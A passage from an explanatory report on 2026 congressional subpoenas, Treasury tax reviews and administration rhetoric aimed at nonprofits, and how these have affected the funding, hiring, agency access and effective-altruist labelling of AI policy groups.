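That summer the committee subpoenaed BreakThrough News and the People's Forum over their links to the funding network of Neville Roy Singham. Both groups accused the committee of McCarthyism (Dorgan (2026), *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*). In September its chairman, Jason Smith, and Representative John Moolenaar alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups and social media to stir up opposition to data centres, and urged the IRS to investigate (Nomani and Mizell (2026), *China ‘throwing gasoline on the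 fire’ in AI data centers race*). Their request was not a finding of wrongdoing, and local opposition to data centres is largely separate from the think tanks' work on frontier AI.

The New York Post reported in August that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax status of left-leaning nonprofits and hoped to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The Post named the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). None of them is an AI policy group. The senators warned that federal law forbids senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer and that violators face up to five years in prison. The head of the IRS had testified earlier in the year that Trump's criticism of opponents did not influence the agency.

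These inquiries show what the government might do to an AI group, but they don't show that it has done so. However, tax information is confidential, so an audit could stay secret unless the group disclosed it.

### Effects on the groups' work

OpenAI's subpoenas have had the clearest measurable effects, though these are small. They took up lawyers' time and left one group unable to get insurance. Measurable effects of the administration's campaign are harder to find.

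Funding does not seem to have fallen. In the summer of 2026, months after Sacks's first attack, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million. Tax records cannot yet show the effect of the September statements, because returns covering that month will not start to appear until well into 2027. There is also no evidence of a hiring freeze. GovAI announced its Washington office and plans to hire on November 13, 2026, about two months after the Pentagon's slogan. Some donors and job applicants may have quietly stayed away, but there is no count of them.

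Access to executive agencies is what the groups are most likely to lose. An official who has read "Americanism, not effective altruism" on a Defense Department account has an obvious reason to decline a meeting with a group linked to the movement, or to choose a fellow from somewhere else. The public would rarely learn of such a decision. The Horizon Institute could help measure the effect by publishing how many of its fellows sought placements in executive agencies, and how many got them, before and after September 2026.

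People had begun to drop the effective altruist label long before the administration started using it. Daniel Colson was already distancing himself from it in October 2023. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay published by Pirate Wires in July 2026, attributes the retreat to scandals, above all Bankman-Fried's fall. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in the same month that Sacks attacked it, though probably not in response, since a large grantmaker is unlikely to have chosen and prepared a new name within days. Officials have now given groups another reason to avoid the label. If more groups do so, outsiders will have to rely on grant records to tell which ones have ties to the movement.
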